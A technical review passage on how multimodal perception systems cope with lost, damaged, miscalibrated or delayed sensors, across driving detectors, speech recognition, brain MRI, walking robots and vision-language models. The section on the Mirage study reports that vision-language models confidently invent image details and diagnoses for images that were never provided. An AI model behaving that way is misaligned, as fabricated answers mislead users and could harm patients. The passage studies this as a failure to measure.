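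**A weak clean score** can inflate retention. If a change to the invented detector cut its clean score from 70 to 60 and left its other scores alone, its retention without B would rise from 0.86 to 1.00. Thai and colleagues warn about this effect, and it appears in the results of Zheng and colleagues, who compared models of similar size on a dataset of stress recordings. The model Flex-MoE scored 0.676 with complete data and 0.682 with half of the channels missing, while another, ShaSpec, fell from 0.783 to 0.716. Flex-MoE had the higher retention, 1.01 to 0.91, but ShaSpec had the higher average score in both conditions.

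These scores are AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, so a model that fell from 0.676 to guessing would still "retain" 74% of its performance.

**A high average can hide a complete failure.** On nuScenes-R, the detector TransFusion has a retention of 0.79, the highest among the fusion systems that Yu and colleagues tested, but it scores 0 with no LiDAR points. The average covers six faults, four of which affect the cameras, and TransFusion barely depends on its cameras. For the fault that limits the LiDAR's field of view, the average uses the setting that leaves a 120-degree wedge of points. Replacing that score with the 0 for complete loss would lower the retention only to 0.74.

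When a fault affects only some of the frames, a single score also averages the affected frames with the normal ones. With the LiDAR frozen in half of the frames, TransFusion's mAP drops from 66.9 to 33.4, almost exactly half. Detection scores aren't simple averages over frames, but this is about what one would expect if the detector found almost nothing in the frozen ones. Yu and colleagues found that scores fall linearly as the share of frozen frames rises, which fits the same explanation. To measure how bad the fault is, a tester should score the affected frames separately.

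Dong and colleagues compared their simulated weather with real recordings from nuScenes. BEVFormer, a camera-only detector, scored 25.0 mAP in simulated rain and 44.0 in real rain, slightly better than its 41.0 in sunshine. The fusion detector BEVFusion scored 66.1 in simulated rain and 68.7 in real rain. The simulation seems to have degraded the images far more than the real rain in nuScenes did.

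Gao and colleagues also checked realism by training classifiers to tell real rain or fog from clear weather. The classifiers then labelled at least 98% of the simulated scenes correctly. This shows that the simulated scenes resemble bad weather more than clear weather, but not that they match real rain or fog. A stricter test would be to train a classifier to tell simulated rain from real rain and see whether it fails.

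Real recordings have a weakness too, because they differ in more than the weather. On the nuScenes data, the LiDAR-only detector CenterPoint scored 56.7 by day and 31.0 at night. A LiDAR supplies its own light, so the night recordings must be harder for some reason other than darkness, perhaps the places and objects they show. A fog chamber gives more control. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) supplements simulated weather with DENSE, a dataset of real fog from northern Europe that includes 1,500 samples from such a chamber.

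Training on a fault usually helps a system cope with that fault, but the improvement may not carry over to others. When Yu and colleagues used their toolkit to damage training data as well as test data, the retention of the detector MVX-Net rose from 0.63 to 0.69. About a third of this rise came from a drop in its clean score, from 61.0 to 59.4, and the rest came from better performance on faults from the same toolkit. CMT ranked first in MultiCorrupt, but MultiCorrupt notes that CMT had trained with randomly missing modalities, so its lead may owe as much to training as to its fusion design.

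To show whether an improvement extends beyond the faults used in training, a test should include some kinds of fault that were kept out of training and report them separately. Thai and colleagues trained their repair modules on image faults of severities 1 to 3 and tested them on severities 1 to 5, so the test added stronger faults but not necessarily new kinds. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) tabulates reconstruction error for each kind of training noise against each kind of test fault, which makes it easy to see how far an improvement extends.

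### From recorded frames to a moving car

All of these suites score systems on recorded data, so a system's mistakes don't affect the frames that follow. In a closed-loop test, the system controls a real or simulated vehicle, and each mistake changes what the sensors receive next.

Two faults with the same average error per frame can affect a car's path very differently. For example, two faults might each cause a heading error of 1 degree in every frame, in a car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour. If the errors alternate between left and right, they nearly cancel. If they all point left, the car drifts sideways by 15 centimetres a second and is 73 centimetres off course after five seconds, unless later steering corrects it. Feedback can also make a fault less serious than it looks, for instance when a detector misses a parked car in one frame and finds it in the next, well before the moving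 car has to steer around it.

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) compared the two kinds of test with 41 camera faults and 31 LiDAR faults. They first applied the faults to recordings, then replayed recordings on the vehicle's own computers to check that the faults could run in real time. Finally, they altered the live sensor data of a full-size Volkswagen as it drove along a 450-metre street with parked cars and three bends.

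Some faults that looked mild on recordings made the car leave its lane or collide, while others cut the offline scores sharply but had little visible effect on the driving. With the cameras, steering could swing widely even when the average error was low. With LiDAR, the damage to detection was more consistent but still predicted driving failures poorly.

Live testing also forced a compromise on realism. Full physical models of weather were too slow, so the researchers used a simpler rule in which a LiDAR point at distance d survives with probability

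P(d) = e^(−αd)

where α sets the severity. With α at 0.01 per metre, for example, 74% of points at 30 metres survive and 37% at 100 metres. The simulated weather in the car was thus cruder than the versions available offline.

The study gives only indirect evidence of how fusion systems behave on the road, because one of its two systems steered from camera images alone and the other found obstacles by grouping LiDAR points according to fixed geometric rules. The street also had no junctions or pedestrian crossings. Still, the mismatch between offline and road results affects how an engineer should divide the work between the two kinds of test. Offline tests can cover hundreds of combinations of fault and severity, while tests with a real car can cover only a few. If the engineer road-tests only the faults with the worst offline scores, the test will miss the apparently mild ones that Lambertenghi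 and colleagues found could cause a crash, so the selection should include some faults that barely changed the offline score.

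## What happens when a sensor is lost

Total loss is the simplest fault to simulate, and its effect depends heavily on which sensor fails. Zhang and colleagues trained seven standard camera-LiDAR detectors in the same setting and ran them on nuScenes-R, once without cameras and once without LiDAR. They also report scores for CMT, MoME and MEFormer, three detectors designed to handle missing inputs.

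| Detector | Both sensors (mAP) | No cameras (mAP) | No LiDAR (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 66.9 | 56.2 | 0.0 |
| BEVFusion-AD (Liang and colleagues) | 68.1 | 57.3 | 0.0 |
| TransFusion | 66.8 | 61.1 | 0.1 |
| UniTR | 70.2 | 62.4 | 0.1 |
| SparseFusion | 70.9 | 57.8 | 0.0 |
| CMT | 69.7 | 61.0 | 37.8 |
| MoME | 70.3 | 61.4 | 40.6 |
| MEFormer | 70.5 | 62.1 | 41.0 |

The other two standard detectors, DeepInteraction and GraphBEV, follow the same pattern. All seven standard detectors lose between 5.7 and 13.1 points when all six cameras are lost, and their entire score when the one LiDAR is lost. The three robust detectors keep more than half of their score without LiDAR, and this robustness doesn't obviously lower their scores when both sensors work. Without cameras, they do about as well as the better standard detectors.

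A model's age doesn't fully explain the collapse. UniTR and CMT both date from 2023 and score within a point of each other with all inputs, but without LiDAR UniTR scores 0.1 and CMT scores 37.8. The later models MoME and MEFormer score about three points higher than CMT without LiDAR.

### Why LiDAR matters more

Part of the asymmetry is unavoidable, because the score rewards accurate positions. nuScenes matches boxes to objects using distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, according to *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which introduced MoME. A camera-only detector has to estimate distance, and a 5% error misplaces a car 15 metres away by 75 centimetres, which is within three of the four limits. At 50 metres, the same 5% error is 2.5 metres, which is within only the 4-metre limit.

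Zhang and colleagues' camera-only detector scored 32.6, so losing the laser data accounts for only about half of BEVFusion-MIT's fall to zero, and the rest comes from the system itself.

CMT's 37.8 is higher than the camera-only detector's 32.6, but this doesn't show that CMT beats a camera-only model with its own image network. CMT has 86.6 million parameters to BEVFusion-MIT's 40.8 million, and such a model might also score above 32.6. Grace-BEV allows a fairer comparison, because Zhang and colleagues built this modified version of BEVFusion-MIT from the same camera-only detector. It scores 32.8 without LiDAR, about the same as that detector, so almost all of its loss is unavoidable.

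Park and colleagues reran most of these detectors from published code and found the same collapse. In their tests, BEVFusion-MIT scored 68.5 with both sensors, 58.8 without cameras and 0.2 without LiDAR. Without LiDAR, CMT scored 38.3 and MoME 42.5. The figures differ by a point or two between the papers, far less than the gap between the two groups of detectors.

Architecture alone doesn't explain the gap. *Exploring Sensor Impact and Architectural Robustness in Adverse Weather on BEV Perception* (2025) reports that transformer-based fusion, in which the network learns which parts of each input to attend to, is more robust to covered sensors than fusion based on fixed geometry. CMT fits this finding, but TransFusion and UniTR also use transformers and score close to zero without LiDAR.

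### Losing part of the LiDAR data

Tests of partial sensor loss show whether performance declines gradually or suddenly. Zhang and colleagues kept 4 of the LiDAR's 32 beams, narrowed its field of view from 360 to 120 degrees, or removed the laser returns from objects at a rate of 0.5.

| Detector | 4 of 32 beams (mAP) | 120-degree view (mAP) | Missing object returns (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (LiDAR only) | 19.7 | 13.2 | 23.4 |
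| BEVFusion-MIT | 41.2 | 20.2 | 34.3 |
| CMT | 52.4 | 41.7 | 64.8 |
| MoME | 53.4 | 48.6 | 65.8 |
| MEFormer | 54.3 | 49.9 | 67.1 |

BEVFusion-MIT loses most of its score when the last few beams are removed. Removing the first 28 lowers the score by 25.7 points, and removing the last four lowers it by the remaining 41.2. With four beams, the model still scores about twice as much as CenterPoint, so the cameras are contributing. It also beats the camera-only score of 32.6, so even a very sparse point cloud is worth keeping.

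A narrower view has a different effect. The 120-degree wedge is a third of the circle, and BEVFusion-MIT keeps 30% of its score, roughly what one would expect if it found objects inside the wedge and almost none outside. Zhang and colleagues call the fall "cliff-like", but these figures look more like a steady slide to zero. The slide is still avoidable. If objects were spread evenly around the car, a detector that scored 66.9 inside the wedge and 32.6 outside it would average about 44:

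66.9 × 1/3 + 32.6 × 2/3 ≈ 44.0

The same calculation for MoME, using its scores of 70.3 and 40.6, gives 50.5, close to its actual score of 48.6. MoME assigns each candidate object to a part of the network that uses cameras, LiDAR or both. When the LiDAR's view was narrowed, Park and colleagues found that MoME sent 62% of candidates to the camera-only part, close to the two-thirds of the circle that had no LiDAR data.

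The results for missing object returns are less certain. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, BEVFusion-MIT keeps 51% of its score, as if it could not detect objects without laser points even in plain view of a camera. Park and colleagues report a score of 63.2 for the same detector and nominal fault, nearly 29 points higher than Zhang and colleagues found. The two papers' scores also differ by 24 points for SparseFusion and 19 for DeepInteraction. The tests may have used different faults, since a rate of 0.5 could mean removing all the points from half of the objects or half of the points from every object, which would be much milder. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the papers nearly agree on UniTR (39.3 and 38.3) and CMT (64.8 and 66.7). Until the difference is explained, neither figure reliably shows how BEVFusion-MIT handles a car that reflects no laser light.

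In a further test, Zhang and colleagues removed LiDAR returns from a growing number of regions that contained objects. BEVFusion-MIT's score fell from 66.9 to 62.8, 57.6 and 50.9 at the three levels of removal. Each drop was larger than the last, but the decline was gradual.

### Adding radar

Losing one sensor can be much less serious when a system has three. In *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, Paek and Kong (2025) trained one network on all seven combinations of camera, LiDAR and radar, then tested it on each combination without retraining. They used K-Radar, a driving dataset with many recordings in bad weather. The scores below are average precision for cars, out of 100, where a predicted box must overlap the true box by at least 30% to count as correct.

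| Working sensors | All weather | Normal weather | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, LiDAR, radar | 79.3 | 78.8 | 65.8 |
| LiDAR, radar | 77.3 | 77.7 | 65.4 |
| Camera, LiDAR | 76.4 | 78.3 | 57.1 |
| Camera, radar | 52.7 | 49.1 | 57.2 |
| LiDAR | 73.0 | 73.0 | 54.5 |
| Radar | 47.3 | 40.7 | 56.5 |
| Camera | 14.8 | 14.9 | not reported |

Performance doesn't collapse with any combination of sensors, and every pair outperforms the better of the two alone. Losing LiDAR still lowers performance the most, by 26.6 points across all weather, compared with 2.9 for radar and 2.0 for the camera. Because training covered every combination, this difference probably reflects what the sensors measure more than a learned tendency to ignore the weaker ones.

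The asymmetry also depends on the weather. Losing LiDAR lowers the score by 29.7 points in normal conditions but by only 8.6 in heavy snow, where losing radar lowers it by 8.7. Radar's higher score in snow doesn't mean that snow helps it, because the snowy recordings show different traffic. Tests on clear days alone would make the radar look almost redundant.

The single-sensor scores come from the shared network, and a model trained only for radar might score higher. For buses and trucks, adding the camera to LiDAR lowers the score slightly, from 54.9 to 53.0.

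### Absent, blank or damaged

The nuScenes-R tests simulate LiDAR loss with an empty point cloud and camera loss with six images filled with zeros. BEVFusion-MIT's camera-loss score of 56.2 therefore doesn't measure how it performs when no images arrive.

Paek and Kong tested damaged sensors as well as absent ones. With a damaged LiDAR, the three-sensor system scored 58.9 for cars, compared with 52.7 when the LiDAR was absent. For the camera, the difference was negligible (77.6 damaged, 77.3 absent). A safety system that switched off the LiDAR at the first sign of damage would have lowered the car score by about six points. The benefit of keeping a damaged sensor on depends on the network having learned to use poor data, and a less well-trained network might do better with the sensor off.

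### Speech recognition without video

The usual measure for audio-visual speech recognisers is the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

An early result in speech recognition shows the same failure as in driving, on a smaller scale. *Recurrent Neural Network Transducer for Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2019) reports an error rate of 20.5% for a model given both audio and video. Without video, the model's error rate rose to 24.0%, higher than the 21.5% of a model trained on audio alone. Randomly dropping the audio during training lowered the error rate with both inputs to 19.8% and taught the model to lip-read almost as well as a video-only system. But it also raised the error rate on audio alone to 46%, about twice that of the other two models.

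Later systems removed this weakness, at least in some tests. *Conformers are All You Need for Visual Speech Recognition* (2023) dropped whole videos, scattered frames, or the start, middle or end of each clip. Errors rose as more frames were dropped, but the model never did worse than its audio-only equivalent. That meets the single-sensor standard directly, because the two models differ only in whether they had video.

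Training a system to tolerate a lost sensor can make it less accurate when all its sensors work. *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames* (2024) compared five Mandarin speech recognisers trained with between 0 and 70% of their video missing. The more video a recogniser had lost in training, the fewer errors it made when most or all of the video was missing, but the more it made with complete video. Its error curve also moved closer to that of an audio-only system, which suggests that its robustness came partly from ignoring the video. *On Robustness to Missing Video for Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (2023) had already reported that the benefit of training with missing video depends on the architecture and the test set.

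Recent work covers harder conditions, in which audio and video fail together. *Scalable Frameworks for Real-World Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that its model, CAV2vec, had an average error of 5.2% in noise when the video was damaged in a way not seen in training. Two earlier models had average errors of 6.5% and 6.1%. Video matters most when the audio is noisy, so testing the loss of video only with clear speech would understate its effect.

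### Brain scans with a missing sequence

A standard MRI examination for a brain tumour takes four kinds of image, called sequences: T1, T1 with a contrast agent (T1CE), T2 and FLAIR. Hospitals often lack one or more of them. *Volumetric Latent Diffusion for Brain Tumour Segmentation with Missing Modalities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with all 15 possible combinations of sequences on 260 examinations. The model was trained on random combinations and marks the whole tumour, including the swelling around it. Its score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their volumes, so 1 is a perfect match.

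| Available sequences | Dice |
|---|---|
| All four | 0.955 |
| Without T1 | 0.922 |
| Without T1CE | 0.914 |
| Without T2 | 0.889 |
| Without FLAIR | 0.766 |
| FLAIR only | 0.904 |
| T1CE only | 0.281 |

One FLAIR scan is more useful than the other three sequences together, because swelling defines the outer edge of the region and FLAIR shows swelling best. Two of the three rival methods also scored between 0.76 and 0.78 without FLAIR, and the third scored 0.70. That agreement suggests that the other three sequences lack some of the information needed, although nobody checked this by training a separate model on just those three.

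Which missing MRI sequence matters most depends on the part of the tumour being segmented. *D3Seg* (2026), which also covers the tumour's core and the part that absorbs the contrast agent, found that losing T1CE noticeably lowered the scores for those two regions, while losing FLAIR mainly affected the score for the whole tumour. But its whole-tumour scores varied little, so the large fall that Nguyen and colleagues measured doesn't occur with every method and test.

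Nguyen and colleagues centred each scan on the known position of the tumour, so the model never had to find it. This probably raised the scores of the weak combinations most, since a model given only T1CE might otherwise miss the tumour altogether. They also put the random variation in their scores at about 0.02, so the difference between FLAIR alone (0.904) and FLAIR with T1 (0.880) may be due to chance.

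### Robots that lose sight of the ground

A walking robot can sense the ground through its joints and with a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view. *PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a four-legged robot on rough ground, slopes and stairs while blocking or badly corrupting its depth images. The robot's controller learned by imitating a "teacher" controller that had a perfect map of the terrain.

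A robot whose teacher always had its map completed none of the 100 trials on any of the five terrains. When the teacher sometimes had to walk without the map, a simple version of the robot succeeded in 73 to 96% of trials, depending on the terrain, and a version that also learned to ignore unreliable images succeeded in 95 to 100%. The joint sensors worked throughout, so the robot that always failed had enough information to walk, but it had never learned to walk using only those sensors.

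A robot can't cross some terrain blind, however well it has learned to walk that way, because it can't feel a gap before stepping into it. *CAP* (2026) tested a simulated humanoid on stairs, platforms, gaps and hurdles with depth images that were heavily corrupted but still partly informative. One controller switched to walking blind when the images looked bad. It succeeded in 80.6% of trials on stairs and in none on the other three terrains. The paper's own controller, which tries to reconstruct the clean image, averaged 97.9% over all four terrains, and 99.6% when the images were clean. The comparison between the two controllers is somewhat uneven, because the switching controller had trained only with normal sensor noise.

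Training on damaged data can also make a system perform worse on clean data. *JEPLO* (2026) ran 500 trials per condition with a LiDAR-guided walking robot. A version trained without blocked views deteriorated sharply under every pattern of blockage. But WMP, a rival method trained with blocked views, was worse at climbing boxes with a clear view than with any of the blockages. The paper tentatively attributes this to WMP having adapted to gaps in its input during training.

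### Questions about an image that never arrived

Vision-language models answer written questions about images. If an image fails to upload, the model still receives the question, and it should report that the image is missing. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking models 200 questions about images that were not supplied, such as one about the type of fracture in a chest X-ray. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details over 60% of the time on average. With added instructions typical of model evaluations, most did so 90 to 100% of the time. Newer models have since replaced these, so the rates may be out of date.

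The researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose several kinds of non-existent medical image, 200 times for each kind. Overall, it invented diseases more often than normal results, and heart attacks and skin cancer were among its common answers.

Standard benchmarks can hide this failure. Across six of them, four leading models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average without any images. This would be a good result for a car's detector, but here it mostly shows that many answers can be guessed from the questions alone. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading image-reading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Training on that benchmark's style of question gave the model an advantage, and the test showed that this advantage is enough to score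 well without seeing the X-rays.

Accuracy also depended on whether the prompt disclosed that the image was missing. When GPT-5.1 was told this and asked for its best guess, it did worse in most categories than when it answered as if it could see the image. Asadi and colleagues suggest that answering as if the image were there lets a model use hidden patterns in the questions, but they haven't established the mechanism. A benchmark designer who asks models to guess in order to find questions that need no image will therefore miss some of them.

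The researchers then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. On a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Some of that fall comes from the filtering itself, which also removes questions that models answered correctly by luck. Random choice among five answers would score 20%, so 15.4% isn't a direct measure of how well the model interprets images.

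A model may also ignore an image it does receive. *Mirage Probes* (2026) tests for this by comparing a model's answers to the same question with and without the image. If the answers match, the image may have made no difference, but the model could also have read the image correctly and reached the answer it would have guessed without it.

Models can be trained to decline to answer, which is easiest when the image is blank. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that its method eliminated invented answers about blank images. The remaining errors involved real images of the right kind that were not the ones in question, such as another patient's scan. The trained models also sometimes refused to answer when the image was valid.

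## What happens when a sensor is miscalibrated, moved or late

A displaced or late sensor still delivers data, but the system puts what the data show in the wrong place. The size of the error depends on the fault and often on the object's distance.

### From degrees to metres and pixels

If the stored angle of a sensor is wrong by θ, an object at distance d appears to one side of its true position by

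d · tan θ

which is 0.87 metres for an error of 1 degree at 50 metres. When the system projects LiDAR points into a camera image, the same error shifts them by about f · tan θ pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the shift is about 17 pixels at any distance.

An error of 10 centimetres in a sensor's stored position misplaces every object by 10 centimetres, whatever its distance, but the shift in the image is smaller for more distant objects.

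| Distance | Shift from 1 degree | Shift from 10 cm | Width of a 1.8 m car | Width of a 0.5 m pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.17 m, 17 pixels | 0.10 m, 10 pixels | 180 pixels | 50 pixels |
| 50 m | 0.87 m, 17 pixels | 0.10 m, 2 pixels | 36 pixels | 10 pixels |
| 200 m | 3.49 m, 17 pixels | 0.10 m, 0.5 pixels | 9 pixels | 2.5 pixels |

At 10 metres, a shift of 17 pixels is a tenth of the car's width, so most of the car's LiDAR points still land on its image. At 50 metres, the same shift is half the car's width. A pedestrian at that distance is 10 pixels wide, so all of the pedestrian's points land on the background. A rotation therefore affects distant and small objects first.

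A delay misplaces an object by its speed relative to the sensor multiplied by the delay, so a delay of 0.1 seconds at 20 metres per second gives an error of 2 metres. Like an error in the sensor's position, this error doesn't grow with distance, but it differs from one object to the next. The delay misplaces an oncoming car by a large distance but doesn't misplace a car ahead that is moving at the same speed as the sensor, so no single change to the stored calibration can correct both. If the car carrying the sensor is turning, the delay also adds a rotation error. At 20 degrees per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds adds 2 degrees, which misplaces an object 50 metres away by 1.75 metres.

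### When only the stored calibration is wrong

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, Yu and colleagues applied random rotations of up to 5 degrees and small position changes to each camera's stored calibration separately. They also ran the same detectors with only the front camera working, which helps interpret the results.

| Detector | Intact (mAP) | Miscalibrated (mAP) | Front camera only (mAP) | Miscalibration loss as a share of camera loss |
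|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D (cameras only) | 34.9 | 24.2 | 3.3 | 34% |
| MVX-Net | 61.0 | 50.8 | 17.5 | 23% |
| PointAugmenting | 46.9 | 43.6 | 31.6 | 22% |
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 66.5 | 64.4 | 16% |

DETR3D was the most sensitive. It uses the calibration to calculate which pixels should show a point in space, then looks up image features there. It has no LiDAR to compensate when those pixels are wrong. On Waymo, another driving dataset, its score fell from 16.2 to 8.0.

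TransFusion lost only 0.4 points on either dataset. Its cameras add little, since removing five of the six lowers its score by just 2.5 points. To account for this, the last column of the table gives each detector's loss from miscalibration as a share of its loss from removing those five cameras. DETR3D's loss in points is about 27 times TransFusion's, but its share is only about twice as large. Even that twofold difference is uncertain, because TransFusion's share is based on a loss of only 0.4 points.

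### Fixed lookup and learned search

How a detector matches image features to LiDAR data also affects its sensitivity to miscalibration. MVX-Net takes image features only from the spot where each LiDAR point projects. If a car's points land on the wall behind it, the network receives the shape of a car with the colours and textures of a wall. TransFusion uses attention to let each candidate object draw on a region of the image, so it can pick up the car's features a short distance from where the calibration puts them.

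*PoIFusion* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes the centre and eight corners of each candidate box and lets the network shift these nine points before it looks up features there. Shifting the points individually raises mAP on normal data by 0.4. But the system projects each shifted point into both the camera image and the LiDAR map. If the sensors are misaligned, a shift that moves a point back onto the car in the image also moves it off the car in the LiDAR map. The network could avoid this only by using some points for the image and others for the LiDAR.

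Searching all the images for information about each candidate object restricts the network less but takes longer. On the same processor, Deng and colleagues measured 115 milliseconds per scene for PoIFusion and 211 for CMT, which searches globally. A faster implementation of attention reduced CMT's time to 160 milliseconds. Even a global search needs some calibration, because the network needs the direction each pixel faces.

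In *Towards a Robust Sensor Fusion Step for 3D Object Detection*, Kårefjärds, Wozniak and colleagues (2023) compared ways of fusing the two bird's-eye-view maps in Liang and colleagues' BEVFusion. They added random errors to the camera calibration, up to the limits shown below.

| How the system combines the maps | No error (mAP) | 10 cm | 1 m | 1 degree | 3 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds them | 55.3 | 55.3 | 49.5 | 53.5 | 46.7 |
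| Stacks them | 47.3 | 47.3 | 41.7 | 46.5 | 37.4 |
| Filter and rescaling (Liang and colleagues) | 57.2 | 56.2 | 49.2 | 54.5 | 46.4 |
| New method | 55.8 | 55.1 | 49.6 | 53.5 | 44.1 |
| New method, trained with noise | 56.3 | 57.1 | 53.9 | 55.9 | 49.4 |

A position error of 10 centimetres hardly matters, probably because the cells of such maps are often about half a metre wide. A 3-degree rotation error lowers the score of Liang and colleagues' version by 10.8 points, more than a one-metre position error does. These two errors displace an object equally at 19 metres from the sensor, and beyond that the rotation displaces it more.

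The new method shrinks the fused map and expands it again, which mixes features from neighbouring cells so that a slightly displaced object can still match. This alone didn't help with large rotations. The score fell by 11.6 points at 3 degrees. The method did much better after Kårefjärds and colleagues added a little noise in the last round of training. They didn't train the older methods this way, so the result is better evidence for training with noise than for the new design.

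### Correcting the error inside the network

Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *MambaFusion*, built a correction for small misalignments into a camera-LiDAR detector. A small network f compares the camera map Q_C with the LiDAR map Q_L and estimates an offset, which the system applies to both maps in opposite directions:

ΔP = f(Q_C, Q_L), then Q_C′ = Q_C + ΔP and Q_L′ = Q_L − ΔP

After the two maps have exchanged information through attention, the system averages them in each cell:

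Q = (g · Q_C / σ_C² + (1 − g) · Q_L / σ_L²) / (g / σ_C² + (1 − g) / σ_L²)

Q_C and Q_L are the maps after that exchange. The network predicts the variances σ_C² and σ_L² and a number g between 0 and 1. A higher g gives the camera more weight. Apart from g, this is inverse-variance weighting, which can't correct a constant displacement, so the method has a separate alignment step.

To test that step, Narayanan and colleagues added errors to the camera positions and angles. They report the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which runs from 0 to 100. Half of the score comes from mAP, and the other half from how accurately the detected boxes give an object's position, size, heading, speed and attributes.

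| Version | No error (NDS) | 0.5 degrees and 5 cm | 1 degree and 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without alignment step | 73.2 | 70.8 | 67.9 |
| With alignment step | 74.8 | 73.4 | 71.6 |

With an error of 0.5 degrees, the version with the alignment step retained 98.1% of its score and the version without it retained 96.7%. Both figures are high partly because nuScenes scoring allows small position errors. At 50 metres, an error of 0.5 degrees shifts an object's apparent position by 44 centimetres, which is within the strictest matching limit of half a metre.

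The alignment step helps more as the error grows. At 2 degrees, the version with the step scored 6.5 points higher than the version without it, compared with 1.6 points higher when there was no error. Narayanan and colleagues also report that the step roughly halved the drop in score at 2 degrees. Together, these figures imply drops of about 9.4 points without the step and 4.5 with it. All of these results come from intermediate versions of MambaFusion, which lack some components of the complete system that scores 77.9.

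### Long range

The nuScenes results cover objects up to about 50 metres away, but a heavy truck on a motorway takes so long to stop that its sensors have to detect obstacles several hundred metres ahead. Xia, Fadadu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Long-Range Perception Against Sensor Misalignment in Autonomous Vehicles*, note that an angular error of 5 milliradians (0.29 degrees) becomes a position error of 2.25 metres at a distance of 450 metres, enough to place a detected vehicle in the wrong lane.

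One study rotated the LiDAR data in 1,000 five-second recordings by up to 1 degree about each axis, then ran SpotNet, a long-range detector, on the result. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of real vehicles found and run from 0 to 1. A detection needed only 10% overlap to count as correct.

| Range | Calibrated (F1) | Rotated (F1) | Rotated, after training with rotations (F1) |
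|---|---|---|---|
| 200–300 m | 0.804 | 0.360 | 0.789 |
| 300–400 m | 0.734 | 0.250 | 0.718 |
| 400–500 m | 0.640 | 0.220 | 0.601 |

The standard SpotNet lost more than half of its score at every range. It anchors detections on LiDAR points, and when those points fall on the image background, it combines them with the wrong features. A rotation of 1 degree moves an object 300 metres away by 5.2 metres, well over the width of a vehicle.

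At short range, the same detector tolerated larger errors. On Waymo recordings, whose labels end at about 85 metres, rotations of up to 5 degrees lowered its score only from 0.693 to 0.640. The shorter range probably explains much of the difference, but the Waymo test scored boxes in the 2D image, where errors in estimated distance don't affect the score.

Training the system on rotated LiDAR data, with estimating the rotation as an extra task, almost fully restored the score. The data evidently still held enough information to find the vehicles, so most of the original loss was avoidable. This training lowered the score on calibrated recordings by at most 0.02. When the system also used its rotation estimate to correct the LiDAR points, the score on rotated data rose by no more than another 0.025.

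A second detector, based on CenterNet, improved even on the supposedly calibrated recordings, from 0.177 to 0.250 at 200–300 metres. Xia and colleagues investigated and found unnoticed misalignments in many of those recordings. Miscalibration may therefore already be lowering scores on "clean" data.

### Late and frozen data

Yu and colleagues simulated a stuck data stream by repeating old frames from one sensor while the other kept updating. The table shows the results with half of the frames frozen.

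| Detector | Intact (mAP) | Camera frozen (mAP) | LiDAR frozen (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D (cameras only) | 34.9 | 17.3 | not applicable |
| CenterPoint (LiDAR only) | 56.8 | not applicable | 26.1 |
| PointAugmenting | 46.9 | 42.1 | 25.3 |
| MVX-Net | 61.0 | 48.3 | 35.2 |
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 65.9 | 33.4 |

The two single-sensor detectors lost about half their scores. The fusion detectors performed well with frozen images but not with frozen LiDAR. TransFusion scored highest on intact data, but its score fell fastest as the share of frozen LiDAR frames rose, and it was already below MVX-Net's when half the frames were frozen.

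The scores fell in a straight line whether the frozen frames were scattered or consecutive. In a consecutive block the data keep getting older, so if age mattered much, the line should have curved downwards. A delay of one frame seems to be enough to cause most of the loss. This is plausible when the vehicle carrying the sensors is moving. At 10 metres per second, a frame half a second old misplaces even a parked car by 5 metres, which is more than the widest nuScenes matching limit of 4 metres.

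The test varied how many frames were frozen but not how late the data were, so it doesn't show whether a delay of 0.05 seconds does serious harm. That delay would shift the apparent position of the same parked car by 50 centimetres.

### When the sensor has moved and its calibration is correct

Once a workshop has measured a displaced camera's new position and updated the stored calibration, the unfamiliar viewpoint remains a problem.

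Estimating distance from a single image shows why this matters. On a flat road, the distance to the point where an object touches the ground is

d = f · h / y

where h is the camera's height and y is how far below the horizon the point appears, in pixels. For a camera 1.5 metres up with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 50 metres away meets the road 30 pixels below the horizon. A network can learn this relation from examples, as a link between a row of pixels and a distance. If the camera then tilts down by 1 degree, the whole scene moves up the image by about 17 pixels, and the car appears in a row that used to mean 120 metres. If the camera tilts up instead, the same car seems to be 32 metres away.

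With an updated calibration, the system gets the car's direction right. The distance stays wrong unless the part of the network that estimates distance also receives the camera's new angle and has learned to use it. Editing the stored calibration can't reproduce this fault, because the images stay the same. A tester needs new recordings from the moved camera or a simulator that can render the scene from its new position.

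### Systems that use no calibration

Some systems learn from examples how a sensor's data relate to the right answer, without ever storing the sensor's position, so they have no stored position to update when the sensor moves. For example, a robot arm may learn to grasp directly from camera images. If its camera turns by 5 degrees, a cup 80 centimetres from the camera appears 7 centimetres to one side, and the gripper may miss it.

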